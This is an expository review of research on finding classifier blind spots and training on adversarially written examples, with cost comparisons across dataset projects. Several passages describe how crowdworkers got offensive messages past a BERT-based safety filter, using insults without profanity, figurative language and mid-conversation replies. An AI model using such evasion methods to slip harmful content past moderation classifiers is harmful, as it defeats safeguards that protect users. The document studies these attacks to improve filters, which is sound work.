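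An owner can look for faults in the policy by comparing reviewers' votes. Careless mistakes will be scattered among easy pages, while a gap in the policy will split the vote on many pages of the same kind. The owner needs several votes per page and has to record how they split, not just the majority answer. Penquitt and colleagues did this for objects in photographs, collecting at least 11 judgements per object and 11 more for ambiguous ones. They used the proportions as the label, so a distant shape that 60% of people called a cyclist would be labelled 60% cyclist.

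Those annotators saw a suggested category, and in some collections they tended to accept it when unsure. The team measured this bias by having people judge a few objects without a suggestion, then corrected the other labels. The same bias could affect reviewers who see the classifier's prediction.

### From single errors to patterns

Reading the confirmed errors, rather than only counting them, at least lets the owner separate serious errors from excusable ones. Vasudevan and colleagues confirmed 378 mistakes and rated 41% of them as major, meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. In 78% of the 378, the classifier had confused similar things, such as two breeds of dog.

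However, a shared type of mistake doesn't always indicate a blind spot. Most pairs of categories that the classifier confused came up only once or twice, and none came up more than five times. The panel concluded that cleaning or adding training data for a few categories would not fix many of the errors.

In *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021) studied a classifier that decided whether a person in a photograph was wearing glasses and was right more than 99% of the time on its test set. They showed Mechanical Turk workers three photographs each that it had got wrong, and asked for a sentence on why it might have failed on each one. The task took about five minutes and paid $1, so the 163 reports cost roughly $54 before fees. The team also collected 55 reports on a model that writes captions, and asked those workers how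 the caption was wrong because the kind of failure was less obvious.

A program pulled common phrases from the reports and placed similar ones close together on a map. Ten people who had experience building such models then used the map to propose blind spots. Seven suggested thin, clear or missing frames, five suggested dark lenses, and four suggested covered eyes. Shadows over the eyes and oddly positioned glasses were each suggested by only one person, so a single reader would probably have missed some of these.

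These proposals are guesses until someone tests them. Workers saw only failures, so even if 20 of their reports mention clear frames, the classifier may still handle most clear frames correctly. A worker may also blame the frames when the real cause is that the glasses sit low on the face. The tool therefore let users search the web for more photographs of the suspected kind and see how often the classifier failed on them. Users could also edit a photograph, for example by darkening the frames, and check whether the classification changed.

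The web search can find errors that are missing from the owner's collection, but it starts from failures that somebody has already found. In this study, the owner needed labelled errors to show the workers, though the team suggests that a deployed product could collect reports from its users instead. Such reports would not help the advertisers' filter much, because nobody has noticed the pages it misses.

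Cabrera and colleagues also tested whether the patterns were useful for training. They added 673 web photographs chosen to fit the patterns, mostly of people with clear frames or covered faces, to the training set. They trained other versions with 644 web photographs that did not target the patterns, or with 600 more photographs from the original source. The targeted photographs gave the best results at almost every size of training set, though the gain shrank as the original training set grew to tens of thousands of photographs. Because one comparison set also contained new web photographs, the result is evidence that choosing examples by pattern helps. The people who proposed the patterns did not have to write anything that fooled the classifier.

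### Describing what a model should have known

Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022), in *What Should You Know?*, studied classifiers that recognise rooms, such as kitchens and conference rooms. In one task, workers named the objects that identify a room, such as an oven in a kitchen. In the other, they named the objects in the parts of the photograph that had most influenced the classifier. If a classifier calls a kitchen a conference room and the influential parts contain chairs but no oven, comparing the two lists gives a specific explanation for the error.

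A program grouped similar photographs and chose one from each group for workers to describe. When the descriptions revealed an error, the program marked the classifier's confident predictions in the same group as likely errors of the same kind. Workers received $1.15 per task, so 300 photographs cost $690 if one worker did each of the two tasks for each photograph.

On the larger of the two collections, with a ResNet classifier, the program used those 300 photographs to find about 930 of 1,543 confident errors. Roughly a quarter of the photographs it marked were false positives. The method scored 31% higher on F1 than Lakkaraju and colleagues' search.

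Most of the benefit came from describing what the classifier had used. Adding descriptions of what it should have used doubled the number of tasks but improved precision and recall by only about 5% each. The extra task helped precision most when the budget was small.

The researchers had created most of the blind spots themselves, for example by removing pictures with ovens from the kitchen training set. The method also found some errors outside these. But it did badly on the smallest blind spots, such as a group of 16 errors that involved a woman at a conference table. It can extend a known pattern to unchecked photographs, but it is likely to miss a pattern that appears in none of the 300 photographs.

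People can also describe unusual cases before anyone tests a model. In *Perspective*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2023) had annotators explain what was unusual about 10,000 photographs. The team sorted the explanations into 20 reasons in four groups: content (the largest), visibility of the object, image quality, and composition. Commercial image classifiers performed poorly on the photographs, even though the annotators had chosen them without seeing any model's output. A classifier's owner can use such a list to decide where to look for mistakes without relying on earlier errors, but the list is limited to what strikes people as unusual.

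### Relabelling and retraining in rounds

Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, repeated the cycle of review and retraining many times. They trained a classifier on 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, then tested it on photographs that also included airplanes, giraffes and clocks. The classifier could not correctly label the new categories, and it labelled one airplane a bird with a confidence of 0.999.

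Each round had four steps:

1. Five people describe every photograph in a pool of about 1,000. The team simulated this step with captions that crowd workers had written for an earlier project.
2. For each confident prediction, a program lists the photographs most similar to it according to the descriptions, and those most similar according to the image features that the classifier uses.
3. The program picks the 100 photographs for which these two lists differ most.
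4. The team adds those photographs to the training set with labels taken from the descriptions, retrains the classifier and refills the pool.

When the program picked only from the three missing categories, accuracy rose from 46% to 83% by the fifth round and then levelled off. But an owner who doesn't know what is missing can't restrict the search this way. When the program could pick from all six categories, accuracy took ten rounds to reach 82%. About 100 photographs of a missing category produced most of the improvement, and more than 200 added little.

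The search itself contributed less than these figures suggest. In the first unrestricted round, 55 of the 100 chosen photographs belonged to missing categories, but those categories made up 51% of the pool, so choosing at random would have found nearly as many. Anyone who can describe a photograph can also label it, and five descriptions of each photograph in the pool would almost certainly cost more than one label for each.

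At first, the classifier was more confident in its errors on the missing categories (0.79 on average) than in its other errors (0.68). Retraining also removed this difference, by the second round of the restricted version and the ninth round of the unrestricted one, which made the remaining errors easier for active learning to find. An owner could therefore use a small number of confirmed errors to make the classifier less certain about the cases in its blind spot, then switch to cheaper labelling.

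The retrained classifier also made new mistakes. Over nine rounds of the restricted version, errors on birds, zebras and trains rose from 2.8% to 5.6% of all predictions. An owner who retrains on confirmed misses needs to keep testing the categories the classifier already handled well.

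## Controlled experiments on training with adversarial and standard examples

The Vidgen project and the injury study both retrained classifiers on adversarial examples, but neither trained a second classifier on standard examples for comparison. Three experiments from 2019 to 2021 made that comparison. In each, some paid workers wrote examples while trying to fool a model, others wrote examples without a model, and the researchers trained the same kinds of model on each collection. None of the three had a group that labelled existing items, so they can't show whether either kind of example trains a better classifier than ordinary labelling does.

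*Dynabench* (2021), which describes an online platform for writing adversarial examples, calls the examples obviously useful for testing models but describes their value for training in general as less certain.

### How the writers worked

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, asked crowdworkers for messages that would be offensive in a friendly conversation with a stranger online. They built their first classifier on BERT, a 2018 language model, and trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. Workers in the adversarial group typed a message, saw how the classifier labelled it, and had two tries to get an offensive message past it. They earned points for success, but the points did not affect their pay.

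After 1,000 messages had fooled the classifier, the team retrained it and started another round. From then on, a message had to fool both the original classifier and the latest one. Three rounds produced 3,000 messages. Another 3,000 came from workers who had the same instructions but no classifier to fool. The team added nine harmless messages for every offensive one in both collections and set aside a tenth of each collection for testing.

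Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, studied models that answer a question by marking the relevant words in a short passage. These models are not classifiers in the usual sense, but the experiment is valuable because the team randomly assigned writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool a similar model called ELECTRA, and the third wrote questions without a model. Because the assignment was random, any difference between the collections comes from the task and not from who chose to do it.

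All three groups worked from the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article. Workers earned $0.75 for writing five questions and marking the answers, which took two to three minutes. Those trying to fool a model earned another $0.15 for each question it got wrong. 984 workers took part, 741 of them as writers. The study cost about $50,000 and took seven months, including pilots.

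Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested what happens when the rounds continue for much longer. Their classifier was trained to predict whether a paragraph implied a given sentence. To make 20 rounds affordable, they used only ten paragraphs, taken from old books. In every round, each of three groups wrote 550 sentences. One group had no model, one faced the same model throughout, and one faced a model that the team retrained after every round. Nobody could work in more than one group. Each round took about a day.

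### What people write when they can see the verdict

Seeing how the classifier labelled their messages changed what people wrote. Dinan and colleagues had annotators compare 100 standard messages with 100 from the first adversarial round, without telling them which was which.

| Feature of the message | Standard | Adversarial, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Profanity | 13% | 0% |
| Other offensive words, such as "idiot" | 12% | 5% |
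| Negation | 12% | 23% |
| Figurative language | 11% | 19% |
| Needs knowledge of the world | 8% | 14% |
| Sarcasm | 3% | 6% |

Word counts over the full collections show the same shift. Words from a list of obscenities appeared in 18.2% of the standard messages, 2.6% of those from the first adversarial round and 1.2% of those from the third. The word "not" appeared in 2.8% of standard messages and 9.8% of third-round messages. Workers had learned that the classifier relied on rude words, so they wrote insults without them, such as a comparison with snakes hiding in the grass.

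The writers in Kaushik and colleagues' study also asked less often about dates and people, which BERT was probably good at finding. Of the held-out standard questions, 33% began with "when" or "who", compared with 25% of a random selection of the questions people wrote against BERT and 18% of those that fooled it. Questions that required reasoning about numbers became more common. Training only on adversarial questions therefore gives a model fewer examples of the ordinary questions it will later have to answer.

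Over 20 rounds, the pressure to find something new had a more useful effect. In Wallace and colleagues' study, people who faced the updated model wrote longer, more complex sentences with a wider vocabulary than people who had no model. Their wording also gave fewer clues to the label. A model that saw only the sentence, without the paragraph, guessed the label correctly 69.7% of the time for their writing, compared with 75.4% for standard writing. Sentence structure kept getting more complex in the updated-model group but hardly changed in the other two.

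### Tests made of adversarial examples

Models trained on adversarial writing did better on tests that people had also written to fool a model. The table gives F1 scores (out of 100) for Dinan and colleagues' original classifier and the two versions they trained on all three rounds of new messages.

| Test | Original classifier | With standard messages | With adversarial messages |
|---|---|---|---|
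| Wikipedia comments | 83.3 | 82.1 | 78.0 |
| Standard messages | 68.1 | 88.0 | 83.7 |
| Adversarial messages | 0 | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The original classifier scored zero by design, because every adversarial message had to fool it. The classifier trained on standard messages caught 58% of the test messages from the first adversarial round and 8% of those from the third. The one trained on adversarial messages caught 86% and 50%, respectively.

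This comparison makes adversarial training look somewhat better than it is. The test messages came from the same rounds as the training messages, so they probably shared many of the same tricks. Nobody tried to fool the classifier trained on standard messages. For a fair comparison, the team would have needed new workers to attack both classifiers, as the contractors did in the injury study.

The protection from three rounds of training also did not extend to a different form of attack. Workers' average score fell from 4.56 points out of 5 in the first round to 1.6 in the third. The team then let them attack the final classifier by replying in the middle of a conversation, where a sentence that is harmless alone can be cruel. The average score rose to 2.89, and 77% of the messages got past the classifier.

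Kaushik and colleagues avoided the problem of shared tricks by using three adversarial tests that Max Bartolo and colleagues had collected earlier with other models. They scored exact match, the percentage of questions where the model marks exactly the right words. RoBERTa, the model behind the Vidgen classifiers, scored 6 to 9 points higher after training on questions that had fooled BERT than after training on standard questions. The paper's text gives 9.3 points for one of the tests, but the scores in its table differ by 10.2. On the hardest test, the score rose from 12.8 to 21.9, so the model still failed most of the questions.

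Not every model gained. ELECTRA improved by about three points on one test after training on questions written to fool BERT, but the gain was no longer significant once the team added the original training data, as most model owners would. Training on questions written to fool ELECTRA itself did not help it.

### Other tests after a few rounds

On the other two tests by Dinan and colleagues, the adversarially trained classifier had a lower F1 than the one trained on standard messages. But F1 counts misses and false alarms equally, and the difference between them matters to the advertisers. In the standard test, the adversarially trained classifier missed 25 of the 300 offensive messages and flagged 82 of the 2,700 harmless ones, while the other missed 44 and flagged 26. It therefore made 19 fewer misses and 56 more false alarms, which could be a good trade when misses are worse than false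 alarms.

Some or all of that difference may come from the threshold, because the team tuned each classifier separately to maximise F1 on messages like those in its training data. Lowering the threshold of the classifier trained on standard messages might have caught the same 19 messages without paying for adversarial examples. The published scores do not show how many false alarms that would have caused.

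Kaushik and colleagues tested models much more broadly, on 12 collections of questions from other projects. Models trained on standard questions usually did better. With that training, BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 collections, and by more than 10 points on 6 of those. The main exception was DROP, whose questions often require reasoning about numbers and were also written to defeat a model.

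### Successful attacks and failed attempts

A collection of successful attacks differs from standard writing because its writers were trying to fool a model and because it excludes their failed attempts. Kaushik and colleagues separated these effects by building three training sets of 11,330 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, the second set contained the same number of questions as the first, drawn at random from all five that people had written to fool BERT, whether or not they had succeeded. The third contained the same number drawn at random from the standard questions about that passage.

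The table shows exact match, averaged over the 12 collections. The original training set had 23,100 questions.

| New training questions | BERT, new questions only | BERT, original and new | RoBERTa, new questions only | RoBERTa, original and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20.2 | – | 46.6 |
| Only those that fooled BERT | 23.4 | 29.3 | 38.0 | 42.2 |
| Random draw from the same writers | 30.2 | 33.6 | 42.6 | 47.0 |
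| Standard | 33.2 | 35.4 | 43.9 | 47.7 |

When the models learned only from new questions, discarding the failed attempts accounted for 70% to 80% of the gap between models trained on successful attacks and those trained on standard writing. Adding successful attacks to RoBERTa's original training set lowered its average score on these tests by more than four points. Adding the random draw instead barely changed the average.

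The random draw also kept most of the benefit. RoBERTa did about as well on the three adversarial tests when trained on it as when trained on the successful attacks. An owner who has already paid for adversarial writing should therefore train on the failed attacks too, because they help the model keep getting right what it already gets right.

Wrong labels may also help explain why the successful attacks did badly, since they are concentrated among apparent errors. The team had other workers check only about 20% of the questions, and discarded all of a writer's work if at least a fifth of that writer's checked questions were invalid. This removes the work of careless writers but leaves in occasional mistakes by careful ones.

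### Twenty rounds on ten paragraphs

Wallace and colleagues expected adversarial writing to do better if it continued for longer. Three of them and five other researchers wrote a test of 1,000 sentences about the same ten paragraphs, aiming for difficult and varied sentences without using a model to write them. They then removed 21 sentences that too many crowdworkers got wrong.

Standard writing produced the most accurate classifier during the first four rounds. Its advantage then disappeared because its classifier stopped improving while both kinds of adversarial writing continued to help. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on writing against the updated model was right on 84.4% of the test. It made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on standard writing, which implies that the latter was right on about 79%. People averaged 93.2% on the test.

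The result also held for ALBERT, another language model, which the writers had not attacked. ALBERT scored 83.1% when trained on standard examples, 84.6% when trained on examples written against the fixed model and 85.8% when trained on examples written against the updated one. It made 16% fewer errors with the last set than with the standard examples, a smaller improvement than the attacked model showed.

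However, the benefit did not extend beyond the ten paragraphs. On two existing tests that used other texts, classifiers from all three groups scored about the same as the initial model, which was not trained on any of the new sentences.

### Why the results differ

When researchers bought only a few rounds of examples, training on standard examples worked at least as well as training on adversarial ones, as measured by tests not designed to fool a model. This was true after one round in Kaushik and colleagues' study, three in Dinan and colleagues' and four in Wallace and colleagues'. The effect of further rounds is disputed, and only one experiment ran long enough to measure it.

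Updating the model explains only part of the late gain. The group that faced a fixed model also finished significantly ahead of the group with no model, and updating added a smaller improvement on top of that. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, by contrast, writers who faced a fixed model did worse than the standard group.

The narrow topic probably matters more. By the end, each of the ten paragraphs had about 700 usable sentences. People writing without a model are likely to repeat themselves long before that, while people writing against a model that already recognises the obvious sentences have a reason to look for others. Kaushik and colleagues' training set had only about three questions per passage, so standard writers were unlikely to run out of ideas. If this explanation is right, a classifier's owner who buys a few thousand examples of a broad category should start with standard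 writing. Adversarial writing would become worthwhile once further standard examples stop helping.

The tests also favoured different methods. The expert sentences were meant to be hard and concerned the same paragraphs as the training data. The 12 question collections came from other sources and contained many plain questions. Neither test randomly samples the inputs a deployed classifier receives, so neither measures the change in its ordinary miss rate. The Redwood study did test on ordinary text and found no measurable change.

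The studies also differed in which examples they kept. Wallace and colleagues had at least three people check every sentence and trained on all that passed, including those that did not fool the model. Their collection is therefore closer to Kaushik and colleagues' random draw than to a set of successful attacks, and it should contain fewer wrong labels.

There is also a theoretical reason not to expect steady progress. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analyses an idealised process in which people can find every kind of error a classifier makes. The classifier's owner adds those errors to the data, trains a new classifier and repeats. Each classifier may still err on a share *ε* of its own training data. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three classifiers has an error rate on the order of *ε*², because two of them have to fail on the same input. If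 *ε* is 5%, *ε*² is 0.25%.

Further rounds may then bring no improvement. Shirali and colleagues prove that, for some problems, the error never falls below *ε*²/8, because later classifiers can lose what earlier ones had learned. In simulations with CIFAR-10 pictures and a collection of sentence pairs, the error also levelled off above zero, although a perfect classifier existed. Wrong labels make this worse, because no classifier can learn randomly labelled items. If the share of such items is larger than *ε*, they come to make up a substantial part of the data.

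This is consistent with the gains after round four in Wallace and colleagues' study. The proof covers the worst case and assumes the owner has unlimited examples in every round. Each round of the study added 550 sentences, so later classifiers also had more training data, and early ones were still far from the limit.

### What the same money would have bought

All three experiments compared roughly equal numbers of examples. Adversarial examples cost more, so comparing equal budgets would have favoured standard writing.

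In Dinan and colleagues' study, the share of messages that fooled the required classifiers fell from 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third, so each success took more attempts. At those rates, 3,000 successes take about 10,000 attempts. The standard group needed only 3,000 attempts to write 3,000 messages, so it could have written more than three times as many for the same effort.

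Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents for any question, plus 15 cents if it fooled the model. About 13,600 of the roughly 50,000 questions that people wrote against BERT fooled it. Each successful question therefore cost about 70 cents in writers' pay, almost five times the price of a standard question. If the owner also keeps the failed attempts, the average price falls to about 19 cents, only a quarter more than a standard question, so discarding failures is expensive as well as harmful. Writers' pay comes to about $27,000 on these assumptions, and the rest of the $50,000 must have gone on pilots, checking and other costs.

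Wallace and colleagues estimated that an adversarial example cost about twice as much as a standard one, because people took longer to write and check it. Checkers also rejected more adversarial examples.

| Group | Sentences written | Sentences that passed the check | Share discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 11,000 | 7,684 | 30% |
| Fixed model | 11,000 | 7,102 | 35% |
| Updated model | 11,000 | 6,911 | 37% |

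If adversarial writing costs twice as much per sentence written, its higher discard rate raises the ratio to about 2.2 per usable sentence. Every round had the same number of written sentences, so the same budget would pay for either 20 rounds of standard writing or ten rounds against the updated model. Wallace and colleagues argue that adversarial writing is still better value because the standard group's accuracy had stopped rising well before round 20. In the first four rounds, though, standard writing was cheaper and gave better results.

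### Later studies and larger models

The models in these experiments are tiny by current standards, and later work offers only indirect evidence about larger ones. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider, 2024) repeated the adversarial approach for German hate speech, still with a small classifier. After four rounds, F1 had risen by 18 to 20 points on the paper's own adversarial test and on the German version of HateCheck, but had fallen slightly on ordinary test sets from the web. The 2019 work found the same pattern in a different language.

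This study also comes closest to a comparison with labelling. In the third round, the classifier flagged 8,056 of a million newspaper sentences as hateful. Annotators checked 3,227 of these, starting with the ones it had flagged most confidently, and found only 48 that were hateful. Goldzycher and colleagues then added 800 examples from each round to the original training data and compared the results. The examples people wrote by hand were more effective than the newspaper sentences, and a mixture of rounds gave the most consistent improvement.

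That is not a fair test of ordinary labelling, because the newspaper search could find false alarms but no misses. The 800 sentences lowered accuracy on direct threats in HateCheck from 94% to 67%, presumably because almost all of them taught the classifier to allow text it had blocked. But the mix of labels can't be the whole explanation. In the fourth round, annotators edited earlier examples to reverse their labels. Although 39% of that round was hateful, 800 of these edited examples lowered accuracy on direct threats to 56%.

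Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, worked with large language models, mainly OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. They trained it on 10,000 ordinary examples of the same kind of task that Wallace and colleagues used, then replaced up to 1,500 of these with other existing examples that the model got wrong or was unsure about. Their harder tests included Adversarial NLI, a collection of examples people wrote to fool earlier models.

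Training on examples the model got wrong did not improve accuracy on either the harder or the easier tests. Training on examples it was unsure about, a form of active learning, raised accuracy on the harder tests by about 1.5 points and made little difference on the easier ones. The 1.5-point gain was significant once the team had repeated the training 20 times. Label errors probably explain why the examples the model got wrong did not help. One of the researchers read 50 examples of each kind and disagreed with the label on 54% of those the model got wrong, 24% of those it was unsure about and 4% of the original data. Active learning therefore worked better than collecting apparent errors that nobody had checked.

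Narrow training data can also harm a large model more than a small one, whether or not the data are adversarial. Training on the ordinary examples raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on similar examples from 85% to 92%, but lowered it on the harder tests from 65% to 60%. For Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy on the harder tests fell from 77% to 66%. Anyone retraining such a model should compare the result with the original model as well as with versions trained on other data.

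The source of the examples still matters for recent moderation classifiers. *ExpGuard* (2026) describes one that screens text going into and out of language models in specialised fields. When the developers removed human-written examples from its training data, F1 on public tests of users' prompts fell from 85.7 to 81.3, a larger drop than removing either of the other two sources caused. The score on the project's own specialised test hardly changed. The comparison does not separate examples written to beat a model from other human-written examples. Stacey and colleagues did not have anyone write new examples either, so the late advantage that Wallace and colleagues found remains untested on a large language model.

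## Records of dataset projects and what their examples cost

Kaushik, Wallace and their colleagues bought examples to compare methods. Other teams have bought them to build public datasets, and their records show roughly what a confirmed error costs. Researchers often use these datasets as tests, so it also matters what a score on them measures.

### Three rounds of Adversarial NLI

For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), Nie, Williams and colleagues collected about 169,000 examples of natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether a passage implies a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Each Mechanical Turk worker received a passage and one of the three labels, then tried to write a sentence that fitted the label but was misjudged by the model. One passage reported that a motorcyclist had collided with a lamppost. The worker wrote that the lamppost was stationary, which the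 passage implies, but the model judged that the passage left this open.

After each try, the worker saw the probability the model gave each label. A worker who hadn't found an error could try again, up to five times per passage in the first round and ten times in later ones. Two other people checked each apparent error, and a third settled disagreements. Workers earned a bonus for confirmed errors, and the team raised the pay as the rounds got harder.

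In the first round, the workers tried to fool BERT. In the second and third, they tried to fool a group of RoBERTa models that had also been trained on data from the earlier rounds. The system picked one at random for each turn so that workers could not rely on the quirks of a single model.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples collected | 18,946 | 47,460 | 102,859 |
| Share that appeared to fool the model | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
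| Share that checkers confirmed as errors | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average tries per passage | 3.4 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Average time per confirmed error | 3 min 19 s | 5 min 55 s | 4 min 44 s |

The first two rounds used Wikipedia passages, and the third added passages from news, fiction and other sources. The confirmed rate on Wikipedia passages alone fell again in the third round, to 6.9%.

Only about half of the apparent errors from the three rounds were confirmed when checked. An owner who counted all the apparent errors would therefore underestimate the cost of each confirmed error by about half.

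The published times probably also understate the work. In the second round, workers wrote 12.4 sentences for every confirmed error but averaged only 6.4 tries per passage, so the time per confirmed error seems to leave out passages where the worker never succeeded or the checkers rejected the result. At the same pace per sentence, including those passages would raise the time from about six minutes to eleven and a half.

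### What the dollar paid for

*Dynabench* reports costs that the builders of three NLI datasets supplied privately. For SNLI and MultiNLI, people wrote sentences without trying to fool a model. Examples that other people had also checked cost about 50 cents each for SNLI and 64 cents for MultiNLI. Adversarial NLI examples cost closer to $1.00 each on average to write and check.

It is unclear which examples the dollar covers, and the cost of a confirmed error varies about tenfold depending on the answer. If every submitted sentence cost a dollar, the project spent about $169,000, or $10.50 for each of its roughly 16,100 confirmed errors. If the dollar covers only the roughly 31,400 apparent errors that somebody checked, each confirmed error cost $1.95. If it covers only confirmed errors, each one cost $1.00.

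Time records help narrow down the price of a confirmed error. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, put the time needed at 45 seconds or more to label an existing NLI example and at least one minute to write a new one. Allowing 45 seconds per check and including the failed passages, a confirmed error in Adversarial NLI took nearly 12 minutes of work. At $10.50 per error, workers would have earned more than $50 an hour, which is implausible for Mechanical Turk. A price of $1.95 would mean about $10 an hour and fits the SNLI and MultiNLI prices, which are also for checked examples.

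*Dynabench* also lists a confirmed error rate of 33.2% for nearly the same collection, but that rate does not match the counts that Nie and colleagues give for each round. If it were right, even paying a dollar for every submitted sentence would cost only about $3 per confirmed error.

These prices allow a rough comparison with standard writing. A RoBERTa model trained on SNLI and MultiNLI got about 7% of SNLI's test examples wrong and about 9% of MultiNLI's. At 50 and 64 cents an example, each apparent error cost about $7, and some of those would turn out to be labelling mistakes. Adversarial writing cost at most a third as much per error if the true price was $1.95, but more if it was $10.50.

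The comparison probably overstates the advantage of adversarial writing. RoBERTa had been trained on hundreds of thousands of SNLI and MultiNLI examples, so it was unusually good at sentences of that kind. If people had written ordinary sentences about the longer passages in Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa would probably have misclassified more of them.

Lin and colleagues priced a written example at five times a label, but in Bowman and Dahl's timings, writing an example takes only a third longer than labelling one, because a labeller also has to read and think about a passage. At $15 an hour, a label costs about 19 cents and a written example 25 cents. The break-even prevalence, below which writing a positive is cheaper than looking for one in a random sample, rises from 20% to 75%, so writing is nearly always cheaper for a task like this.

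Nie and colleagues acknowledge that collecting examples without a model is probably cheaper, but argue that a model learns more from adversarial examples. When they replaced part of the SNLI and MultiNLI training data with the same number of adversarial examples, RoBERTa's accuracy on first-round examples rose from 45% to 73%, while its accuracy on SNLI and MultiNLI changed by half a point or less. The gain was measured on examples from the same project, a weakness shared by the tests by Dinan and colleagues. The lack of harm on ordinary examples is more informative. Nie's team trained on both failed and successful attempts to fool the model, which Kaushik and colleagues later found worked better.

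### Two projects that kept track of time

Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan timed their own work in a contest to fool a question-answering model (*Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, 2022). All three had postgraduate degrees in linguistics or language processing. They wrote 100 questions, about half of them alone and the rest in groups of two or three.

The contest's software counted 45 of the questions as successes. A person working alone needed 25 minutes and 37 seconds per success. Pairs needed 46 minutes of combined working time, and groups of three needed 74. Romero Diaz and colleagues found the work less tedious in pairs. A pair took about as long by the clock as one person did, but an employer would have had to pay both people.

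Participants spent some of that time learning how to beat the model. Their solo success rate rose from zero in the first session to 61% in the fourth. A short project pays for this learning but gets little use from it.

The software also made mistakes, because it accepted the model's answer if enough of its words overlapped with the writer's answer. When asked what a film producer was working on, the model named *Tinker Tailor Soldier Spy*, and the software marked this as correct even though the right answer was a sequel to that film. The writers found ten model errors that the software had missed in this way. Counting them would cut the solo time to about 21 minutes per success. However, outside reviewers had not yet checked any of the questions, and the writers had skipped passages that looked too difficult.

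Vidgen and colleagues paid their annotators by the hour but do not report the total hours, so only a maximum cost can be calculated. Ten people worked on the project for 12 weeks and ten for four weeks, on flexible schedules. If all of them had worked 37.5 hours a week, they would have earned £96,000 for 41,255 entries, or £2.33 per entry. The classifiers missed 37.7% of the 22,262 hateful entries, or about 8,400, so each confirmed miss cost at most about £11.40. The real figure is lower, possibly by a lot, because many annotators will have worked part-time.

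That upper limit covers more than writing, because annotators also earned their hourly rate while checking each other's entries and attending a half-day training session, individual sessions and daily meetings. The total also combines minimal edits with direct attacks on the classifier, so the cost of a miss found by direct attack alone could be quite different.

### The prices side by side

| Project | Per example submitted | Per checked example | Per error |
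|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, no model | Unknown | 50 cents | About $7, not rechecked |
| MultiNLI, no model | Unknown | 64 cents | About $7, not rechecked |
| Adversarial NLI, assuming $1.00 per checked example | 19 cents | $1.00 | $1.95, confirmed |
| Kaushik and colleagues, questions against BERT | 19 cents | Unknown | 70 cents, mostly unchecked |
| Romero Diaz and colleagues, working alone, at $15 an hour | $2.75 | Unknown | $6.40, unchecked |
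| Vidgen and colleagues, ceiling | Unknown | £2.33 | £11.40 per miss, confirmed |

In the last column, the first five rows count any wrong answer as an error, whereas the last row counts only hateful texts that the classifier missed. If false alarms count too, the ceiling for the Vidgen project falls to about £6.40.

Much of the variation in price reflects how long people needed. Writers took about two minutes per success against BERT in Kaushik and colleagues' project, about nine minutes of writing in Adversarial NLI, and 26 minutes as solo contest entrants. The later projects attacked stronger models, which fits the expectation in *Dynabench* that each new round will cost more than the last. But the tasks and writers also differed, so the records can't show how much of the increase came from the models.

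Hiring skilled writers raises the cost considerably. At an illustrative specialist rate of $60 an hour, a solo success in the contest would cost about $26, not including the cost of checking it.

The table also leaves out most of the fixed costs. An owner needs an interface, computers that return the model's prediction within seconds, and staff to write instructions, answer questions and settle disputes. Only the Vidgen figure includes the cost of training annotators, and it leaves out the cost of the two experts who supervised them. In Kaushik and colleagues' study, writers' pay was a little over half of the total budget. An owner who wants a few hundred examples will probably spend more on setting up the project than on the examples.

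### Why the attacked model scores zero

Nie and colleagues built their test sets entirely from confirmed errors, so BERT scored zero on the first-round test, as Dinan and colleagues' original classifier did on theirs. The score doesn't measure how often BERT errs on other sentences, and comparing it with other models' scores is misleading.

Suppose filter A misses 5% of hateful pages, filter B misses 10%, and their misses are unrelated. A firm builds a test from the hateful pages that A missed. Filter A scores 0% on this test and filter B scores 90%, although B misses twice as many hateful pages overall.

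In the second round of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa, the model that workers had attacked, scored 19.3% on the resulting test, while BERT scored 32.6% after training on nearly the same data. On MultiNLI, RoBERTa was between four and five points better than BERT. BERT did no better on the adversarial test than guessing, which would score 33%. RoBERTa did worse than guessing because the workers had kept only sentences that fooled models of its kind.

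Bowman and Dahl object that such a test rewards developers for building a model that makes different errors, even if it makes just as many. A developer could, for example, avoid the data the attacked model was trained on. They also point out that the test leaves out whatever the attacked model already does well. If a filter catches every common slur, a test built from its misses will contain few of those slurs, and a new filter that ignores slurs could still score high.

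Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured these effects with 18 language models and four existing datasets, so nobody wrote new examples. A program trained many simple classifiers on the internal text representation of one model, called the adversary. It then removed the test examples that the classifiers usually got right, and repeated both steps until few such examples remained. Each of the 18 models served as the adversary in turn.

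Most of the models had scored between 80% and 90% on MultiNLI, but none scored above 45% after filtering with one of the strongest adversaries. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Part of this was chance, since the scores were now so close that a handful of examples could change a model's rank. But models also consistently dropped several places when the filter used their own pretrained version, except for the weakest models, which were already near the bottom.

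The program also tended to keep examples that people disagreed about. In two of the datasets, five people had labelled each example, and they agreed less often on those left after filtering, especially when the adversary was strong. Some of these examples may be truly difficult, but others are probably ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Comparing models on the filtered test therefore depends heavily on the examples whose labels are least certain.

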